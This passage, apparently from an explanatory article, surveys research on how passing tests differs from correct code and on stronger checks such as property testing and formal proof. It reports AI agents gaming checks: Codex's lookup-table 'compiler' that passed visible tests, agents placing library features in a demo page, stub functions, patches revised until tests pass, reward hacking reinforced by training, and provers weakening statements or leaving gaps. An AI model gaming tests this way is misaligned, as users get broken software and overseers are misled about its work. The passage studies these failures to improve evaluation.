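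The last column counts passing patches that had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or leaving a function early. GenProg's five correct patches repaired only two of the 105 faults.

Most of GenProg's patches did not produce the right outputs, even on the tests used to select them. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

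The patches that did pass were mostly deletions. A feature often had only one test, the one that exposed the fault, so deleting the feature was enough to remove the failure. One libtiff fault was a badly written check for numbers that are too large. The generated patches deleted the check, which brought back an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 faults and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two. When the researchers corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests eliminated the false acceptances, but GenProg's search still couldn't reach a correct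 patch.

### A second, held-out suite

Until about 2015, researchers seldom judged repair systems on whether their patches were actually correct, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured correctness with a second test suite that the repair tool never saw.

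The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, which students had submitted in an introductory course. For each program, the instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment, and the researchers generated a second, mostly automatically, to run every branch of the instructor's solution. GenProg and RSRepair (also called TrpAutoRepair) produced patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then checked the patches against the generated tests.

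Every patch passed all the tests it was built from, but with either tool the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches built from a larger part of the instructor's suite did better. Patching was more likely to worsen than improve programs that already passed most tests. Voting among several patches for the same fault helped little.

Patches built from the generated suite and graded on the instructor's were much worse. In one case, a student's function for finding the median of three numbers failed one of the six generated tests, on the numbers 2, 0 and 1. GenProg made the function return the third number in nearly every case where the second is smaller than the first. The failed test was the only one of the six with such an input, and its median is the third number, so the patched function passed them all. But for 6, 2 and 8 it returned 8, whereas the student's version had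 correctly returned 6.

The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final versions often failed held-out tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' repairs and the tools'. The students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, and each suite had only six to ten tests, so the 75% figure may not apply to other software.

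### Revising a patch until it passes

Language models write better patches than GenProg did, but the selection effect remains. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had one tool write a patch and another write a test for each of 449 tasks, both from the issue. If the patch failed the test, a language model could revise either of them, up to 15 times. The benchmark's hidden tests then checked the patches that passed.

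| What the model saw while revising | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: passing patches that failed the benchmark | GPT-4o: passing patches that failed the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first patch passed | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 58 of 176 (33.0%) |
| The generated test and details of the failure | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| Only that the test had not yet succeeded | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

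Only part of the increase after revision is due to the revising itself. Patches were revised only on tasks where the first attempt had failed, and those tasks were probably harder. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark also showed that some hidden tests reject valid repairs. Still, most patches that passed only after revision failed the benchmark. Claude's revisions produced 22 newly passing patches but a net gain of five solved tasks, after subtracting the repairs that revision broke.

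Hiding the text of the test made little difference. A model that receives only a pass or fail result can keep changing the patch until it passes.

The researchers also showed the models the benchmark's own tests for each issue. Of the patches that then passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed older tests because they had broken something else. Claude solved 14 more tasks with the tests visible, a gain of about three percentage points.

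Revising code in response to test failures can't correct a fault that the visible tests miss. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed hidden ones. In one set of 55 tasks, all of DeepSeek V4 Flash's first attempts passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests.

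### A compiler that looked up its answers

An AI agent has since submitted a program very similar to the invented lookup table that returned "banana" for unknown inputs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and a suite that tests each feature separately, but not a second suite that tests the same features in combination.

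On the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC, ran them, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler and kept the table because it ranked programs by their score on the visible tests.

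Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and never made them work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and it could group rows, but it couldn't group by a column that came from a join.

The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced it from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

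Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". That seems too strong, because combining features is harder than building them separately, and an agent that had never seen the visible tests might also score lower on the hidden suite than on the visible one. Without such an agent for comparison, we can tell how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, but not how much of the gap comes from the agent working towards the tests.

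### A working demo without its library

A Microsoft study, *Building to the Test*, makes such a comparison. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table from one web framework, React, as a reusable library for another, Angular. A library does nothing visible until a program uses it, so the 222 tests operate a demo page that is supposed to call the library.

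Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each worked on the task nine times, using GitHub's Copilot agent. In a third of the runs, they had no access to the tests. In the rest, they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. In half of the runs with test access, they were also warned to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

| Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the demo did some of the library's work |
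|---|---|---|
| None | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
| Yes, with the warning | 161 to 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Yes, without the warning | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

The agents without access to the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries. With access, the scores were almost perfect, except for one GPT-5.5 run in which the agent never ran the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the 12 runs, the agent had written features such as sorting or column resizing directly into the demo, and the library either lacked these features or contained an unused second copy of them.

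To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the library and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. Another GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

More hidden tests of the table's behaviour would not reveal this problem, because the demo behaves like the original. There is no code that another program can reuse, and the tests don't check where the code is.

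The comparison is not perfectly even. The agents without access built no demo, so they had nowhere else to put the features, and the researchers had to write a demo for each library before they could test it. Each model also had only three runs in each condition, on a single task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is.

The same study contains evidence in favour of visible tests. In four of the six runs in which Claude had access to the tests, its library implemented all of its own functionality and passed all 222 tests. Without access, Claude's libraries passed only 165 to 189. The same tests guided the work and measured the result, so it is unclear whether untested behaviour improved as well.

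### Stubs and shortcuts

An agent that writes both the code and the tests can leave a function as a stub, which only returns a fixed value. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checks for this by replacing working functions with stubs and running the agents' tests on them. In paperless-ngx, a document manager, one function processes incoming e-mail. GPT-5.4 tested it only on messages that the program had already seen. The function should do nothing with those messages and return 0, so a stub that always returns 0 passes the test. The reference tests use messages that the function must delete, move or mark as read.

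Agents don't usually take shortcuts, at least on small tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on small projects, each with a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice. The lookup-table compiler, by contrast, came out of a long search that kept the highest-scoring version. Such a search gives a rare shortcut many more chances to appear, and is then more likely to keep it.

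### Test results as a training reward

Reinforcement learning on code applies the same selection to the model itself. The model writes programs, a suite runs them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. Of the two compilers above, training would favour the table. Rewarding correct programs can make the model a better programmer, but wrong programs that pass earn the same reward, so training also reinforces whatever produced them.

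A simpler method is to collect programs that pass and train a model to imitate them. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the collection will include false acceptances, which the model learns from as if they were correct. Even a few may affect its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite the Countdown-Code experiment, in which training data containing 1% cheating examples led to severe reward hacking once reinforcement learning began. They also cite a benchmark of agents that use tools, in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. These rates cover exploits in general, not just code fitted to tests.

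Whether test feedback helps depends on the tests. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train one agent to write tests and another to repair code, each with its own reward. With tests that the test-writing agent produced before this training, the repair agent solved fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks than with no tests. Training the test writer is meant to make its tests useful to the repair agent.

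By making the task clearer, tests can also help a model that has had no extra training. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models solved more problems when the prompt included tests. The gain was nearly as large when the prompt also told them not to use the tests, and smaller when it showed only some of them. A few programs that had passed earlier failed once the prompt included tests. The tests shown were also used to grade the programs, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to those tests rather than better code.

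### What hidden tests restore

Hidden tests provide new evidence because they were not used to choose the program. In the table at the start of this section, a search with r = 1,000 leaves ten wrong programs for every correct one. If a hidden suite rejects 99% of those wrong programs, one remains for every ten correct ones, and the share of correct programs rises from 9% to 91%. But the programs that passed the visible suite may have faults that both suites miss. If half of the wrong programs also pass the hidden suite, the share rises only to 17%.

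The hidden suite therefore needs to differ from the visible one in more than its inputs. The SQL database failed SpecBench's hidden suite because that suite combined features that the visible tests had checked separately. Hidden tests can also be weak, as Yu and colleagues found with those in SWE-bench Verified.

A hidden suite also loses its value if people keep using its results. Suppose a developer submits 100 different wrong programs, each with a 1% chance of passing the hidden suite. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, even if the developer learns only whether each program passed. If a program that passed is then run on a new suite that is equally strong but misses different errors, its chance of passing is again 1%.

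Replacing the tests regularly is easiest for benchmarks like ProgramBench, where the original program supplies the expected outputs. New tests can also restore the independence that bounds such as the rule of three require, as long as the tester draws the inputs at random and nobody revises the program after seeing the results.

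## Stronger checks and what each leaves open

ProgramBench gets its expected results from the original program, but most software has no original to copy. A tester can instead state a rule that every correct output obeys and have a computer check it on thousands of inputs.

### General rules on generated inputs

In property-based testing, the tester supplies a rule and describes the kind of input, such as "lists of whole numbers". A tool then generates inputs, runs the program on them and checks the rule each time. An obvious rule for a sorting function is that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it. This function obeys the rule on every input:

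```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

If a test of a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass, however many inputs are generated. The tester also needs to check that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If this second check compared only lengths, a function that returned the right number of zeros would pass, and if it required only that every input item appear in the output, a function that dropped repeats would pass.

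Together, the two rules determine the output for any list of numbers, because there is only one way to put the numbers in ascending order. For records, more than one output can satisfy both rules. If two customers have the same age, either can come first in a list sorted by age, so a specification needs a third rule to require that they stay in their original order.

*Effective LLM-Driven Code Generation with PYTHONESS* (Levin, Gwilt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that has a language model write a function and then checks it against the developer's tests and rules. The paper's example of a rule is that each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, and the Python library Hypothesis chooses which positions to try. Levin and colleagues argue that such rules help stop a model from fitting its code to a few examples, and a short lookup table would indeed fail quickly. But a function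 that always returns 0 obeys the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. Two ordinary tests on the first two numbers would expose it, and those two values and the rule together determine the whole sequence.

Generating inputs is easy. It is harder to find rules strong enough to exclude wrong programs, and to choose inputs that can make those programs fail. Lists drawn at random from a million numbers would almost never expose the error in ChatGPT's common-elements function, however good the rule.

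### Relations between runs

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen proposed in 1998, checks relations between the outputs of different runs. For example, a program that computes sine should satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x).

Suppose a program approximates sin(x) by x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only for small x. It returns 0.9447 for x = 1.234 and 0.9612 for π − 1.234 (about 1.9076). Because sin(x) = sin(π − x), the two results should agree apart from rounding, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct value of either. But this check would miss the error in a program that computes 2·sin(x), which also satisfies the relation for every x.

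The method also works for non-mathematical programs. If a booking site lists 1,671 places to stay in Sydney, nobody can easily check the list. But adding a price limit should only remove places, so a hotel that appears only in the filtered list reveals a fault. A price filter that always returned nothing would pass this check, just as the empty list passed the first rule for sorting.

Each check can be done with as few as two runs of the program, but someone who knows the subject has to think of the relations. The method is useful when expected outputs are hard to obtain, as with phone graphics drivers. In 2018 Google bought GraphicsFuzz, a company that researchers from Imperial College London had founded to test such drivers this way.

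### Comparison with a second program

Differential testing needs no rule, because the tester runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences, as EvalPlus and PatchDiff do.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of each program to check a translation. An AI agent solved programming problems in Rust, and a tool translated each solution into Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. The researchers kept a program only if the Rust version passed its reference tests and the Lean version gave the same outputs. Solutions to 2,045 of the 2,356 problems met both conditions. The comparison can reveal a bad translation but not a mistake in the Rust program, because a faithful translation makes the same mistake.

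Differential testing can be no more accurate than its reference, and some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of changes to open-source projects. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's own change. Audits had often found unusual cases that the original changes handled badly. In one audit, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code. A differential test that used this code as its reference would have counted the vulnerable behaviour as correct.

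An output that differs from the reference can still be correct. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CODESPECBENCH*, left out 147 of 2,494 programming problems for this reason.

### Judgement by experts

Rules and comparisons check what a program does, but a reviewer can also judge whether the code is clear and does what the user meant. However, reviewers disagree, as METR found when maintainers rejected human patches that their projects had already merged. Having experts read every patch from every model would also be slow and expensive.

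FrontierCode's maintainers write down their standards once, and programs and language models then apply them to each patch. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe its 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote them, spending over 40 hours on each. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The checks include:

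- **Hidden tests.** If a valid solution uses different function names or error messages, a language model can adapt the tests to it.
- **The agent's own tests.** These must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- **Scope.** A patch may change only certain files, or only so many lines.
- **Quality.** A language model compares the patch with written instructions about style and design.

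Each task's author also tries to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong solution to check for false acceptances, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to check for false rejections.

One task is to write a function that prints all of a C++ program's warnings. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, so no test of the current program's output could detect the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the new place. This is a blocker under the project's criteria. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and left a comment, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are subjective.

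The October 2026 version has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a similar place nearby. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on other criteria. At least 45.5% of Claude's patches must therefore have cleared every blocker.

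Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark's false acceptance rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models won't train on them. The criteria also cover only what their writers thought of, and the hidden tests still check only a sample of the program's behaviour.

### Proof for every input

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a program adds the squares from 1² to n² in a loop, and the specification requires the result n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. The total starts at 0, which matches the formula for n = 0. If the total matches the formula after k steps, the next step adds (k + 1)², and algebra shows that the new total matches the formula for k + 1. The total therefore matches the formula after any number of steps.

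For a machine to check such an argument, someone has to write the specification as a formal statement, usually with a precondition that defines the permitted inputs (D in the earlier notation) and a postcondition that defines the acceptable outputs (A(x)). A small program called a kernel then checks every step of the proof. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking it is mechanical, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

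Whoever writes the proof must not be able to change the statement being proved, though. An AI agent could replace the statement with an easier one, add a convenient axiom, or leave a gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. EasyProver, built by Ganguly and colleagues, freezes the statement and rejects proofs with gaps or unapproved axioms.

A proof also applies only to the program as the formal model describes it. If the model treats Java's integers as having no size limit, (lo + hi) / 2 always gives a valid midpoint, and the faulty binary search could have been proved correct. Numbers in the translated Rust programs have a fixed size, so a prover must also show that no sum overflows.

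### The argument for proof-based benchmarks

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require such proofs because better test suites can't close the gap between passing tests and being correct. HumanEval was followed by HumanEval+, and SWE-bench by SWE-bench Verified and then UTBoost. Each new suite caught errors, but because it was finite, it could still miss others. Amrollahi and colleagues also warn of the risks of using test results as a training reward.

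Their deepest argument concerns questions that no algorithm can answer for every program, such as whether a program always stops. Running more tests can't get around this limit, but a proof can, because it only has to cover one particular program. Someone supplies the argument for that program, and the kernel checks it. Some correct programs will still lack a proof, since the search for one may fail.

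To measure how far models are from this standard, they used two sets of small Lean tasks. *Verina* (2025) has 189, and VeriBench has 153, including 55 adapted from HumanEval. A model saw the formal specification and wrote a function, which then went through up to four stages:

1. Lean checks that the code is well formed. The model may retry three times.
2. Lean runs the task's tests.
3. If the function passes, the same model has up to 50 attempts to prove that it meets the specification.
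4. If that fails, the model has up to 50 attempts to prove that some permitted input breaks the specification.

Each function ends up in one of five groups:

| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6 on Verina | GPT-5.1 on Verina | Claude Opus 4.6 on VeriBench | GPT-5.1 on VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 (15.3%) | 35 (18.5%) | 1 (0.7%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Passed the tests but proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
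| Passed the tests, neither proved nor refuted | 113 (59.8%) | 101 (53.4%) | 59 (38.6%) | 43 (28.1%) |
| Failed a test | 10 (5.3%) | 8 (4.2%) | 61 (39.9%) | 52 (34.0%) |
| Not valid Lean code | 37 (19.6%) | 45 (23.8%) | 32 (20.9%) | 57 (37.3%) |

### What the zeros mean

Across the four runs, 382 functions passed the tests. The models proved 66 of them correct, refuted none and left 316 undecided.

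The zeros provide no evidence of false acceptances, but they don't rule them out either, because a wrong function counts as undecided unless the model finds a counterexample and proves that it is one. Amrollahi and colleagues say that their experiment measures how often a model can support its code with a machine-checked verdict, not the tests' error rate. They concede that most of the undecided functions are probably correct, and report that every one they inspected was.

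The 66 proofs don't settle the question because they aren't a random sample. Models succeed first on the functions that are easiest to prove correct, so we can't use the rule of three to derive a bound from these proofs.

Functions this small don't seem harder to refute than to prove correct, although Amrollahi and colleagues suggest that refutation is harder because the model has to guess a failing input. Property-based testing can find such inputs, and Ganguly and colleagues can run such a tool before they look for a proof. Once a failing input is known, Lean can often confirm it by running the function and the specification.

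Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* shows that a better prover can find refutations on Verina. Its system, Aristotle, proved that 160 of the benchmark's own reference implementations met their specifications and that 23 did not, which settled 96.8% of the tasks. Shanker (2025) announced this result in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* in December 2025, some months before the position paper.

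One of the 23 functions returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2, in which 4 and 1 both appear twice. Harmonic first describes this as a bug in the algorithm, and then explains that the specification handles ties wrongly. The counterexample proves only that the algorithm and the specification disagree, so a person has to decide which one to correct.

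A model's function that agreed with such a reference implementation on every input would pass the tests, but a strong prover could refute it. The zeros may therefore be partly due to a weak search for counterexamples, unless Verina's maintainers had already corrected those specifications.

### Newer provers

Proof search has improved quickly. When Verina appeared in 2025, the best reported score was 4.9% with a single attempt at each proof, according to Ganguly and colleagues. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* announced a score of 100%, which the Verina team had confirmed. In October, EasyProver also settled all 189 tasks by proof or refutation. It used Claude Fable 5 without additional training and gave the model helper agents that could try many approaches at once.

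Those figures are for proofs about programs that the benchmark supplies, while the position paper's models had to verify their own code. *P³* (2026) allows a closer comparison, because its agents wrote both the program and the proof. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 68.8% of Verina's tasks with a plain setup, and on 74.6% when it planned the program and proof together. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 and worked as an agent, so the gain over 15.3% has several causes. Still, most of the 59.8% that the position paper left undecided now seems to be due to limits of the models and search it used.

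Amrollahi and colleagues expected a stronger prover to shrink that group. They also warned that proof-writing might fall behind unless benchmarks soon required it. These results make that warning less pressing.

Proofs have also become cheap for some tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a Lean proof of every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of contest problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The paper leaves open how well this approach would work on customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

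Larger or more realistic programs remain harder. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements about the translated Rust programs. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that stated an explicit contract for the function. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing both code and proofs for 43 projects with several modules, and the strongest setup completed 27.

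### Six faults from SWE-bench

Verina's functions are short, so Amrollahi and colleagues also tried formal specifications on faults from real projects. They chose six SWE-bench tasks from about 20 they had attempted. For each one, they wrote simplified Lean models of the old code and the gold patch, and one specification for both. Lean confirmed that the repaired version meets the specification and that the old one doesn't.

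| Project and function | Fault in the old code | What the specification requires | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy, classifying equations | Treats mixed powers as a sum of equal powers | If the function accepts an equation, all its exponents are equal | x⁴ + y² = c |
| SymPy, derangements (rearrangements that leave no item in place) | Compares each candidate with the sorted list, not the original | An accepted candidate differs from the original in every position | Original [1, 0], candidate [1, 0] |
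| scikit-learn, logistic regression | Copies the starting weights into both rows | The two rows have opposite signs | A starting weight of 1 |
| scikit-learn, Lasso | Reduces a list of one weight to a bare number | The result is a list | Data with one feature |
| Astropy, recognising FITS image files | Checks another argument after the file name has failed | If there is a file name, only its extension counts | A wrong extension and an argument that looks like FITS data |
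| Astropy, combining data masks | Crashes if only the first data set has a mask | The function always returns a result | A mask on the first data set only |

The specifications are short, with a median of 28 lines. About half of SWE-bench's tasks involve mathematical libraries, for which Lean already has much of the groundwork. Verifying code that spans several files, keeps state or runs concurrently is still a largely open problem.

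The case studies do not show that a specification improves SWE-bench's grading. Amrollahi and colleagues stress that each project's test suite accepted the faulty code, but SWE-bench also uses fail-to-pass tests, which by definition reject it. They would need to present an AI-written patch that passes those tests but violates the specification, and they don't.

The specifications are also very incomplete. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a derangement filter that rejects everything would satisfy its specification. So would an equation classifier that never accepts, a Lasso function that returns any list, and a mask function that returns any mask. A useless program could be proved to meet any of these four specifications, just as one met the first sorting rule. The team wrote each specification to separate one known fault from its repair, and says that further requirements would be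 easy to add.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof guarantees that a program meets the specification someone wrote, which may not be what they meant. CodeSpecBench measures how well language models write specifications. A model is given a task description and writes Python checks for the permitted inputs and acceptable outputs. The checks must accept every valid example the researchers collected and reject every invalid one. The best models did this for 48.6% of 2,347 single functions and 20.2% of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most errors on the SWE-bench tasks came from failing to find or load other code that the checks needed. All the models were from 2025.

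Some specifications misstated what the function should do. One task is to replace every full stop in an internet address with "[.]". A model wrote a correct function, but then wrote a specification that forbids full stops in the result. Since "[.]" contains a full stop, the specification rejects every correct answer. Chen and colleagues also found a specification that accepts a wrong answer. They judged the specifications by running them on about 215 examples per function, so a specification that passed could still be wrong.

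Specifications written by people can also contain errors. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean tasks adapted from HumanEval, with specifications written by hand. According to *Clever* (2025), a program could not satisfy these specifications without doing the task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents write their own specifications from the task descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the official ones. The disagreements revealed errors in 80 of the 161 official specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

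Of the 80 errors, 48 came from pitfalls in expressing a requirement in Lean. A common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose a function has to work for positive numbers. The requirement should be written as "if n is positive, then the result is correct". If it is written as "n is positive and the result is correct", it is false for n = 0 whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it for every n.

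Other errors made a specification too weak, which a valid proof does not reveal. Each agent proved programs correct against between 24 and 34 of the flawed specifications. Earlier property-based testing of the specifications had flagged only 18 entries. The best agent proved its programs correct for 92.3% of the tasks with sound specifications, so the specifications had become a bigger obstacle than the proofs.

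Amrollahi and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that a specification is one explicit statement, which reviewers can read and dispute, whereas the intention behind a test suite is scattered over its examples. Experts would review each specification once, and every later model would benefit. The CLEVER audit partly supports this, since the errors were specific enough for everyone involved to agree on them. But the benchmark's developers had missed at least half of them before agents searched for them, so careful reading is evidently not enough.

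CodeSpecBench runs specifications on known right and wrong answers, which can expose some mistakes. Refutations can expose others, and Vero has a formal procedure for using them to correct the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues recommend combining property-based tests with review by an AI agent while the benchmark is being written. They also suggest proving that at least one program satisfies each specification, which would rule out impossible ones.

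### Why tests are still useful

Amrollahi and colleagues do not propose abandoning tests, which reduced the number of functions they had to try to prove in their own experiment. On VeriBench, the tests rejected 61 of Claude's 153 functions before any proof attempt. Running the tests takes little time, whereas each function that passed could use up to 100 proof attempts.

Even a few tests can improve a program considerably. Levin and colleagues asked their tool for a function to find neighbouring runs of increasing numbers. With only a description, the tool accepted a function that passed 469 of the 1,111 private tests on the contest site LeetCode. When it also had to satisfy nine ordinary tests, it revised its code twice and produced a function that passed all 1,111. This is only one case, but nine tests are much easier to write than a formal specification.

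Tests also work on software that nobody has specified. A person can look at a chart, decide it is wrong, and record that case as a test without being able to give a general rule for what makes a chart right.

If an assertion accepts every correct output, a single failure proves that the program is wrong and gives the programmer an input for finding the fault. A failed search for a proof does not show that the program is wrong.

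A test also runs the real program, with its compiler and libraries. In the logistic regression case, the simplified Lean model of the old code returns one row of weights, [1]. The real program returns two identical rows, because NumPy silently copies the first into the second. The specification rejects both results, but only running the real code would reveal that the model and the program differ.
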